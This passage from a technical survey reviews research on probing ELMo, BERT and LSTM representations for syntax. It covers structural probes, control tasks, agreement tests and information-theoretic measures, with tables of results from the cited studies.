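|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Layer 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Layer 0 plus an untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT (12 layers), layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT (24 layers), layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
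| BERT (24 layers), layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Layer 0 does worse than the simple chain because it contains no information about word order. The untrained LSTM does better, but mostly by making small changes to the chain. ELMo's layer 1 makes 43% fewer errors than the untrained LSTM, so the probe needs more than vectors that mix neighbouring words to produce trees this good.

The vectors encode syntax trees only approximately, although Hewitt and Manning conclude that entire trees are implicitly embedded in them. With 77% of links correct, a sentence with 20 links has four or five wrong ones on average, so few long sentences can have a completely correct tree.

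Layer 1 was ELMo's best layer, as in most of the classifier tests. However, in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) applied the probe to separate ELMo models for 13 languages. They combined the predicted distances and depths into directed trees, and layer 2 generally did best. Their models were trained on only 20 million words each, and the annotation was also different, so it is unclear why the results differ. Layer 1's advantage in syntax may not hold for every ELMo model.

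The trees take up only a small part of the vector space. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions of the transformed vectors and found that UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128. The original vectors in ELMo and the larger BERT have 1,024. They wondered why ELMo and both versions of BERT needed about the same number. The trees themselves may be part of the reason, because representing a 65-word tree exactly takes 64 dimensions in any encoder.

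### Is a parser a better probe?

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether syntax needs a specially designed probe. They kept the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and changed only the training objective, using a standard one for parsers. For a sentence with the correct tree $T$, it is:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T}d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'}d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

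The second term is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, so the difference is zero when the correct tree is the shortest one. The parser therefore does not have to get every distance right, as long as it places linked words near each other and other words farther apart.

On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead measured distances along the links of the predicted trees, the parser was ahead on average, though by only 0.0006. They tentatively prefer UUAS, and argue that anyone who introduces a new measure has to show why it matters.

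One reviewer objected that the parser is trained on syntax trees, so it can't show whether the encoder had formed trees by itself. The researchers replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. Hewitt and Manning had already told their own reviewers that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but that they wanted to test an "extremely strict" hypothesis, that the vectors encode the distance in the tree between every pair of words.

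Both sides have a point, because they test different claims. The parser is a better measure of how much of the tree a single matrix can recover, and by that measure the structural probe underestimates BERT. The parser is less informative about whether distances across the whole sentence follow the tree, which was the new claim in 2019.

### Nonsense words

A probe might link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, without using the sentence's grammar. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in test sentences with invented ones that look like English. Each invented word had the same detailed part of speech as the original, including endings such as the plural, so the correct tree stayed the same. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained the structural probe and the parser on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa vectors for normal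 sentences, then tested them on the nonsense sentences.

The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline of static embeddings with word positions. The structural probe did worse. The researchers compared its distance correlation with that of a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

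The probes may be at fault for relying on meaning in normal sentences, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the encoders lack syntax. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words for that. Replacing a real word with an invented one also removes some grammatical information. For example, a reader who knows "chased" expects an object after it, but an invented verb doesn't create that expectation. The drop therefore shows that the probes depend on familiar words, but that dependence may be only partly due to meaning.

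They also point out that the probe tests only a small part of syntax. Five words can form only 125 different trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of these trees are far more common than others. With directions and the 36 labels in their annotation scheme, the number rises to just over a billion.

### Which tree?

Linguists don't agree on a single correct tree for a sentence. Kulmizev and colleagues compared two annotation schemes. For "chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies links "chased" directly to "room", while a more surface-oriented scheme links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room". The probe recovered Universal Dependencies trees better for most languages, by about 3 points at layer 7 of multilingual BERT. Basque, Turkish and to a lesser extent Finnish were exceptions. Full parsers did about equally well on both schemes (89.9 and 89.6), so the probe's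 gap isn't simply due to one scheme being harder to learn.

This could mean that the encoders represent links between content words more directly. But the preference was also related to the shape of the trees, and Universal Dependencies trees are flatter, so the probe may just be better at recovering flat trees.

The geometry also appears in languages other than English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a later study in which a single matrix recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in 11 languages.

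### Tests on newer models

The trees aren't much easier to recover from larger models. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained 64-dimensional probes on five transformers. The best UUAS was 81.5% for the 12-layer BERT, 78.3% for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 76.2% for ModernBERT. ELMo's 77.0% in 2019 is in the same range, although the newer figures come from a different part of the treebank.

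The scores behind these averages vary widely by kind of link. Links within fixed expressions such as "up to" scored highest. Links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the lowest. In BERT, three properties explained 74% of the variation between kinds of link: the average distance between the two linked words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of the words on which others depend. Greater variety lowered the score, which Vigneaux and colleagues interpret as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax.

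They also tested a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS was 9.3%, about what random trees would score on 20-word sentences. The researchers take this as evidence that the trees depend on learning from normal word order. But ELMo's layer 0, which has no access to word order, reached 26.8%, so the loss of word order may not be the only reason for the low score.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found a strong bias towards nearby words in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting just three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", an extended version of the probe produced more wrong trees than right ones, often linking the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse". The 2019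 blog post had shown, in only four sentences, that BERT kept subject and verb close despite such intervening nouns.

How predictable the words were made little difference. This is compatible with the nonsense-word results because an unexpected word, unlike a nonsense word, is still familiar, so the encoder can use what it has learned about the word's grammar. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the errors on distant words: most links in the training data join adjacent words, the encoders may represent trees in a way that no linear map can recover, or the encoders may get the structure wrong. The probe still did far better than a baseline that used only word order.

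Across models, a better tree score doesn't seem to go with better grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 32 transformers. It tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The structural probe's UUAS explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. For some difficult sentence types, the paper also checked whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's result on that link matched the model's result on the pair in only 40 to 60% of cases.

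## Does learning to predict words produce the linguistic structure?

A good probe score doesn't prove that ELMo learned grammar from predicting words. Part of the score can come from the network's architecture, as the random-weight ELMo showed. ELMo was also trained on about 800 million words, and it might have learned as much from the same text with a different training objective. To separate the effects of the objective, the architecture and the amount of text, researchers have to vary one and keep the others fixed. The earliest comparisons didn't do this; for example, the four networks that Blevins and colleagues tested differed in both objective and training data.

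### Four objectives for one kind of network

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, trained two-layer LSTMs on four tasks. These were English-German translation, language modelling (using a biLM with a forward and a backward model, like ELMo's), skip-thought (encoding a sentence and generating a neighbouring one) and autoencoding (reproducing the input). Every encoder produced 1,000 numbers per word in each layer.

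Zhang and Bowman took their text from a standard collection of 5 million English-German sentence pairs. For the three objectives that need no translations, they could add 58 million English sentences from online news discussions. They trained separate networks on 1, 5, 15 and 63 million sentences.

Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and assigned each word in Penn Treebank sentences one of 45 POS tags or one of 1,327 CCG supertags. They also trained probes on 1% of the labelled sentences, or a few hundred. The table gives accuracy for the best contextual layer.

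| Training objective | Sentences | POS | POS, 1% of labels | CCG | CCG, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biLM | 63 million | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| biLM | 1 million | 96.4 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 82.8 |
| Translation | 5 million | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 63 million | 95.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 78.4 |
| Forward language model | 63 million | 95.4 | 93.3 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Autoencoder | 63 million | 91.8 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 68.6 |
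| None (untrained) | – | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Most common tag for each word | – | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

A biLM trained on 1 million sentences beat a translation encoder trained on 5 million and a skip-thought encoder trained on 63 million. When the biLM and the translation encoder were both trained on 5 million sentences, the biLM scored only slightly higher on part-of-speech tagging, at 96.6% to 96.0%. ELMo had beaten CoVe, which was trained on translation, by four points on the same kind of test. Most of that gap probably came from something other than the training objective, such as ELMo's character-based input or its larger corpus.

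The autoencoder did poorly, as autoencoders had in the earlier translation studies. It had the same text and layer size as the biLM, yet with all the labels it scored below an untrained network. Training it on more text didn't consistently help.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that language models do well partly because they make a prediction at every word, as a tagger does. Their comparison of translation systems with and without attention supports this. With attention, the decoder can use the encoder's vector for each word, while without it the decoder has only a summary of the whole sentence. With 5 million sentence pairs, POS accuracy from the second layer was 96.0% with attention and 92.9% without. But in the skip-thought encoder trained on the same amount of text, attention lowered second-layer accuracy from 86.1% to 76.4%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

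### What random weights can do

Zhang and Bowman set an LSTM's weights to random values between −0.1 and 0.1 and never trained them. It came within about 3 points of the best biLM on POS and 8 on CCG. With 1% of the labels, its POS accuracy dropped to 74.5%, below the 81.8% from giving each word its most common tag. The same cut in labels lowered the biLM's accuracy by only 2 points on POS and 9 on CCG.

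They attribute the difference to memorisation. In an LSTM with random weights, each word's vector still contains some information about the neighbouring words. Given enough labelled sentences, a probe can memorise thousands of word combinations, learning for example that "back" is a noun when "her" is nearby. A few hundred sentences contain too few of these combinations for this to work. The probe needs far fewer examples if training the LSTM has already given similar vectors to words with similar grammatical roles.

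To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained a probe to name the word a fixed number of positions away from a given vector. The untrained LSTM did better at this than every trained one. The trained encoders still gave better tags, so their advantage can't come from a more exact record of neighbouring words. However, the test covered only about 1,000 words of medium frequency, leaving out very common words such as "the" and "of", which are among the best clues to a neighbour's part of speech.

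Kunz and Kuhlmann later objected that a random network might record neighbouring words less well than a trained one, but here the random network recorded them better.

Even without training, the network's first layer did better on POS than its second, with 93.8% against about 90.4%. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the lower layer's advantage on POS may come from the design of deep LSTMs rather than the training task. ELMo's first layer also does better on POS than its second, but by only half a point.

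In Zhang and Bowman's own biLMs, which layer did better on POS tagging depended on how much labeled data the probe was trained on. Layer 2 led by 0.2 to 0.4 points with all the data, but layer 1 led by 0.3 to 0.5 with only 1% of it. A probe with a hidden layer and plenty of examples can apparently recover what layer 2 stores in a less convenient form. ELMo's half-point gap came from a linear probe, so it might also shrink or reverse with a hidden layer and enough examples.

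Layer 1 was better for identifying adjacent words, while layer 2 tended to be better for identifying more distant ones, especially in untrained networks. Random LSTMs with up to four layers showed the same shift. A progression from local to wider context can therefore arise without learning. It isn't clear that this explains ELMo, because Kunz and Kuhlmann found that ELMo's layer 1 was better than layer 2 for identifying words up to three positions away.

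### Twelve training tasks on a small corpus

Liu and colleagues compared training objectives using ELMo's architecture. They trained twelve copies on the same sentences from the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words. One copy was a biLM, and each of the others learned to predict a different set of human labels, such as POS tags, supertags or dependencies. They then used linear probes to test every copy on nine target tasks, mostly with different texts. The table gives average scores for some of the copies, along with an untrained ELMo and the original one.

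| Training | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biLM | 66.53 | 65.91 | 65.82 | 66.49 |
| Dependency labels | 56.15 | 64.41 | 63.60 | 66.07 |
| CCG supertags | 56.70 | 64.45 | 63.71 | 66.06 |
| Parts joined by "and" | 50.24 | 49.93 | 48.42 | 56.92 |
| None (untrained) | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 | 54.42 |
| biLM, Billion Word Benchmark | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 | 78.90 |

The biLM was the best of the twelve on average, but its lead shrinks to 0.4 points when the probe can mix the layers. On dependency labels in web text, however, the copy trained on dependency labels scored 90.0 at its best layer and the biLM 86.9. On POS tags, the copy trained on POS tags scored 90.5 and the biLM 87.5. The biLM's lead came from tasks such as recognising names (57.2, against 52.0 for the next best copy) and labelling what prepositions express. With only a million words, the encoder learned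 a broader range of things from predicting words than from any one set of labels, but less syntax than from syntactic labels.

More surprisingly, the small biLM's layer 0 did slightly better than the layers above it. Liu and colleagues infer that a language model's early success comes from information about individual words. But some of the layer 0 scores look too high for vectors without context. On semantic tags, layer 0 reached 90.2%, compared with 84.0% for the original ELMo's layer 0 and about 82% for giving each word its most common tag. On the functions of prepositions, it reached 67.3%, compared with 52.4% for the original. A context-free vector for "for" is the same in every sentence, so the probe has to give "for" the same label every time, and better training can't raise the score much. Some context may have got into the vectors reported as layer 0, so these scores are weak evidence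 for a claim about how language models learn.

The effect of more text is clearer. At layer 1, the same architecture scored 65.91 when trained on the treebank and 79.05 when trained on the Billion Word Benchmark, which is about 800 times as large. On part-of-speech (POS) tagging in web text, layer 1 of the treebank biLM scored 86.6% and layer 1 of the original ELMo scored 95.6%, so there was a lot left to learn after the treebank's 50,000 or so sentences. But Zhang and Bowman's biLM gained only half a point on POS tagging when its training text grew from 1 million to 63 million sentences. The two studies used different probes and texts, but together they suggest that a biLM learns most of what it will learn about parts of speech from the first million sentences or so.

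### Two very different untrained networks

The untrained ELMo averaged 39.26 at layer 1, below its layer 0. Its second layer got 55.9% of POS tags right, while the second layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM got about 90%. It is odd that the architecture alone contributes so much in one study but seems to do harm in the other.

The untrained contextual layers scored zero on two tasks, name recognition and error detection, which partly explains their low average. Without these tasks, layer 1 would average about 50, still well below layer 0's 63.5.

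Liu and colleagues also used a different probe, a linear classifier, which can add up evidence from the numbers in a vector but can't easily learn that a combination, such as "back" with a trace of "her", calls for a particular tag. Most of their target datasets were also smaller than the Penn Treebank, and Zhang and Bowman had shown that an untrained network does badly when labels are scarce.

The starting weights may matter as well. Zhang and Bowman gave every word its own random input vector, from which a probe could memorise the word's usual tag. The untrained ELMo computed its input vectors by applying random filters to the letters, and a probe on these vectors scored only 77.1% on part-of-speech tagging. Liu and colleagues don't describe how they set the random weights. If they were too small, each layer would shrink the signal, which would explain why information about the word itself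 seems to fade between layer 0 and layer 1. Tenney and colleagues chose the matrices in their random-weight ELMo to avoid this problem.

An untrained network's score therefore depends on the probe, the number of labelled examples and the starting weights as well as the architecture, so it isn't a fixed measure of what the architecture contributes. Both studies still show that training makes grammatical information much easier to extract with a simple probe or from a few examples.

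### Predicting in one direction only

ELMo also has a backward model, which is trained to predict the previous word rather than the next one. Zhang and Bowman tested how much this backward model matters by training a forward-only model with vectors of the same size. It scored about 2 points lower than the biLM on POS tagging and 8 points lower on CCG supertagging. Even after training on 63 million sentences, it scored slightly lower on CCG than the untrained encoder, which reads in both directions.

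The likely reason is that the forward model's vector for a word has no information about the words after it. The supertag for "pushed" in "Mary pushed John" specifies an object on the right, which the forward model hasn't reached. GPT, the only left-to-right encoder that Liu and colleagues tested, had the same weakness. Its best layer scored 82.7% on supertags, compared with 93.3% for ELMo. In edge probing, where the probe also gets the vector of the later word, GPT scored within a point of the 12-layer BERT on dependencies.

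With 1% of the labels, the forward model beat the untrained encoder by 14 points on CCG, despite seeing only one side of each word, so the gap doesn't mean that models learn little syntax from next-word prediction. But a claim about ELMo's vectors has to include the backward model, because a word's full grammatical description often depends on what follows it.

### Agreement tests

Researchers can also test a language model's grammar without a probe, by looking at its own predictions. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used the agreement between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". They call an intervening noun with the wrong number, like "cabinet", an attractor. A language model passes if

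$$p(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})>p(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

The test uses only the words to the left of the verb, so it is fair to forward models. No classifier learns from grammatical labels, so a good result can't come from a probe learning the task.

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million such cases from Wikipedia. They first trained a 50-unit LSTM specifically to predict whether each verb was singular or plural, using the correct answers as training labels. Its error rate was 0.83% overall and 17.6% when four attractors came between the subject and verb. The architecture of an LSTM is therefore not a major obstacle to learning agreement.

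A language model of the same size had an error rate of 6.78%. Most sentences are easy, and even a network that received only the common nouns and learned from number labels had an error rate of 4.2%. On the hardest sentences, the language model did worse than guessing. Linzen and colleagues then tried a Google model with more than a billion parameters, the large forward LSTM whose dimensions ELMo's designers later halved. With a single attractor, it chose the wrong verb 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the small language model on the same sentences. They concluded that word prediction alone isn't enough to teach an LSTM this kind of syntax.

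Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTM language models on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. In their test sentences, at least three words separated the two words that must agree. They also made nonsense versions by replacing each content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model should still prefer "finds" to "find", but it can no longer rely on which words usually occur together.

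| Accuracy (%) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM did much better than the count-based model in every language. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only about three points above the LSTM in each case. The sentences that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the LSTM.

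Some of this accuracy doesn't require long-distance syntax. In Russian, an LSTM that could see only five words at a time came within about three points of the full LSTM's accuracy on nonsense sentences. Words between the two that must agree can reveal the right form, as when several adjectives all agree with one noun. The English results show a larger benefit from long context, but they come from only 41 original sentences and two constructions.

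Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on sentences from the 2016 test, where it made far fewer errors than the Google model and came close to the network trained on number labels. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that LSTMs with enough capacity do well on this test.

Limited capacity can explain why a language model with 50 units failed, but not why the Google model did. Gulordava and colleagues point to careful tuning and leave the details open. The training text may also have mattered, because the Google model was trained on news, while the test sentences and Gulordava and colleagues' training text both came from Wikipedia. Whatever the cause, the negative result of 2016 applies only to the models tested. An LSTM can learn long-distance agreement from word prediction,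 but low perplexity on news text doesn't guarantee that it has.

Across 68 LSTMs per language, models with lower perplexity tended to do better on agreement, with correlations ranging from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. Gulordava and colleagues take this as a sign that grammar helps a model predict words. Larger networks also tended to have lower perplexity, so size may have improved word prediction and agreement separately.

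### What does a language model learn first?

If prediction teaches linguistic structure, in what order does a model learn it? Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed a two-layer forward LSTM through 50 passes over 227 million words of Wikipedia. They compared its vectors with those of separate LSTMs, rather than probing it. They had trained these LSTMs to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic tag or the topic of the text, using the word's source Wikipedia article as the topic label.

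The method for this comparison comes from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*. It takes the vectors that two networks produce for the same words and drops the directions in which they hardly vary. It then pairs up directions from the two networks so that their values correlate as strongly as possible. If the $i$-th pair has correlation $\rho_i$ and the two layers have sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$, the similarity is the average:

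$$\bar{\rho}=\frac{1}{\min(m_1,m_2)}\sum_i\rho_i$$

The value can theoretically reach 1, but two language models that differed only in their random starting weights reached about 0.64, which is a more realistic maximum.

In both LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the part-of-speech network, less similar to the semantic ones and least similar to the topic network. Similarity to the topic network also took longest to settle and was still rising late in training. The input layer, by contrast, started out similar to the input layers of all the other networks and grew less similar to them, which suggests that it first learned properties useful for any language task and then specialised in predicting words.

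Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech early because they quickly improve its predictions, and learns topic later. They avoid claiming that syntax provides a scaffold for meaning. Parts of speech may instead be so frequent and predictable that they hold back the learning of rarer features. The topic comparison is the least certain, because the topic network was right only 36% of the time.

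Layer 1 reached its final state slightly after layer 2, whereas Raghu and colleagues had found that lower layers settle first in a five-layer LSTM. A network can therefore learn simple categories early even if its lower layer doesn't settle first.

Scores on ordinary probes stayed nearly flat while the language model continued to improve, and Saphra and Lopez conclude that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. But they took their first measurement after a full pass over the text. Zhang and Bowman's biLM had come within half a point of its final POS accuracy after 1 million sentences, a small fraction of that amount. The scores may have stayed flat because the model had already learned most of what the probes could measure.

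## Does a high probe score reflect the encoder or the probe?

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may learn a linguistic task from its labels instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Suppose an encoder did no grammatical analysis and gave each word a vector from which one could recover the whole sentence. With enough labelled examples, a large enough probe could learn to tag or parse from these vectors, as an ordinary parser learns from plain text. Earlier results suggested that this is also a problem in practice. An untrained LSTM came within about three points of the best biLM on POS tagging, and adding a hidden layer to the probe raised ELMo's score on one constituent task by eleven points.

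### Tagging with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising alone. For POS tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar and context don't help with this control task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise its tag, so it can only guess the tag of a word that never occurred in training.

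Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe on ELMo's layer 1 tagged 97.2% of words correctly with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. Probes with hidden layers were much less selective:

| Probe on ELMo's layer 1 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
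|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improves accuracy by 0.1 points on real tagging and 21.6 points on random tagging. The larger probe has more than a million weights, compared with about 46,000 in the linear probe, so it has far more room to store arbitrary pairs of words and tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes are bigger than they need to be. Training on fewer sentences made probes with hidden layers more selective, at least for part-of-speech tagging, but the most popular remedy, dropout, did not reliably do so. Dropout switches off random units during training.

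The larger probe also made some mistakes of its own. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural name, while the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name, which is harder for a linear probe to do. If they are right, these mistakes reflect the probe rather than ELMo.

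### Why accuracy may misrank ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two contextual layers and an untrained LSTM run over ELMo's layer 0. They added a second task, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each vocabulary word has one rule, which always links it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table gives results for the simplest probes, which were linear for tags and bilinear (scoring each pair of words with a single matrix) for links.

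| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Tag selectivity | Real links | Link selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

Layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.6 points on real part-of-speech tags, about the same gap as in the original ELMo study. But it leads by 6.0 points on random tags, where the only useful information is which word the vector represents, so words are easier to recognise in layer 1. Since a word's identity is also a strong clue to its real part of speech, layer 1 could score higher on real tags without encoding any more about grammar in context. The difference in accuracy doesn't show whether it encodes more, and the same doubt applies to any ranking of layers on a task where the word alone reveals most of the answer.

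However, selectivity can't replace accuracy for ranking layers. If two layers encoded context equally well but only one also kept a clear record of the word, that layer would have lower selectivity. Layer 2's higher selectivity thus shows that its probe depends less on memorised words, but Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

On links, layer 1 is 5.2 points more accurate than layer 2, and its selectivity is slightly higher. With a hidden layer in the probe, layer 1 is still more accurate (92.5% against 89.5%), but its selectivity falls to −1.0, while layer 2's is 1.4. Selectivity can be negative even when the vectors encode much of the tree, because real links change with the sentence and so can be harder to learn than a fixed rule for each word.

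The comparison with the untrained LSTM shows more clearly why the control matters, because accuracy alone could suggest that training had taught ELMo's layer 2 nothing about parts of speech. With a hidden layer in the probe, layer 2 reached 97.0% on real tags and the untrained network reached 97.1%, but selectivity was 8.8 for layer 2 and 1.6 for the untrained network. The probe on layer 2 had less help from memorised words, so it must have relied more on something ELMo had learned.

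### Can one layer contain more information than another?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding a label in the vectors and learning the task. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a label $Z$ and a vector $\mathbf{h}$:

$$I(Z;\mathbf{h})=H(Z)-H(Z\mid\mathbf{h})$$

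Here $H(Z)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a word's label, and $H(Z\mid\mathbf{h})$ is the number still needed by someone who has the vector. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but every probe sets an upper limit on it. If the probe gives the correct label $z$ a probability of $q(z\mid\mathbf{h})$, then:

$$H(Z\mid\mathbf{h})\le\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(z\mid\mathbf{h})\big]$$

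A better probe brings the limit closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe one can train, however complex. On this view, a deliberately simple probe just underestimates the information.

Their next step undermines the whole enterprise. They assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector. An ideal decoder could then recover the full sentence, and the word's position in it, from a single vector. A vector computed from a sentence can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does, and under this assumption it doesn't contain less either:

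$$I(Z;\mathbf{h})=I(Z;\text{sentence})$$

For ELMo, this means that layers 1 and 2 tie on every task, since both contain all the information in the sentence. An untrained network would tie with them if its vectors were also unique. The definition therefore rules out any ranking of contextual layers. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call the search for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical" under their definition, because the answer is known in advance.

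The assumption itself has held up well. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers trained to predict the next word give different inputs different vectors, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. They found no two inputs with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from one layer's vectors. The proof doesn't cover LSTMs such as ELMo's, but nothing suggests that ELMo often gives different inputs the same vector.

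The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues point to what the definition leaves out. They trained 50 deep probes for each of eleven languages, kept the best, and calculated how much multilingual BERT adds to the word $w$ alone:

$$\text{gain}=H(Z\mid w)-H(Z\mid\mathbf{h})$$

About 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags remained with fastText, a static embedding, and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. But the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data for the probes. So even strong probes could not always extract information that had to be present, and two layers can differ in how hard that information is to extract. The paper recommends that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

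Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had blamed the 97.0% from ELMo's layer 2 on the use of accuracy as the measure, but Pimentel and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the probe was still too weak. By their own argument, however, an ideal probe would give layer 2 and the untrained LSTM the same score, which would reveal even less about what ELMo learned in training.

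### How many bits do the labels cost?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov propose measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label it gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to send, and a label it gives a probability of 0.95 takes about 0.07. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send or learn it.

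The first of their two methods, the variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights $\theta$ directly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2 p_\theta(z_i\mid\mathbf{h}_i)$$

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ of likely weights, and training turns it into a distribution $\beta$. The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, so it is small for a simple probe. The second term is the length of the code needed to send the labels.

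The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends the labels in $S$ blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it for the next block:

$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{s=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j\in\text{block }s}-\log_2 q_{s-1}(z_j\mid\mathbf{h}_j)$$

Each of the $n_1$ labels in the first block takes the full $\log_2 K$ bits to encode, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. For each later block $s$, $q_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on all earlier blocks. If a probe can learn the task from few examples, the later blocks take few bits and the total is small.

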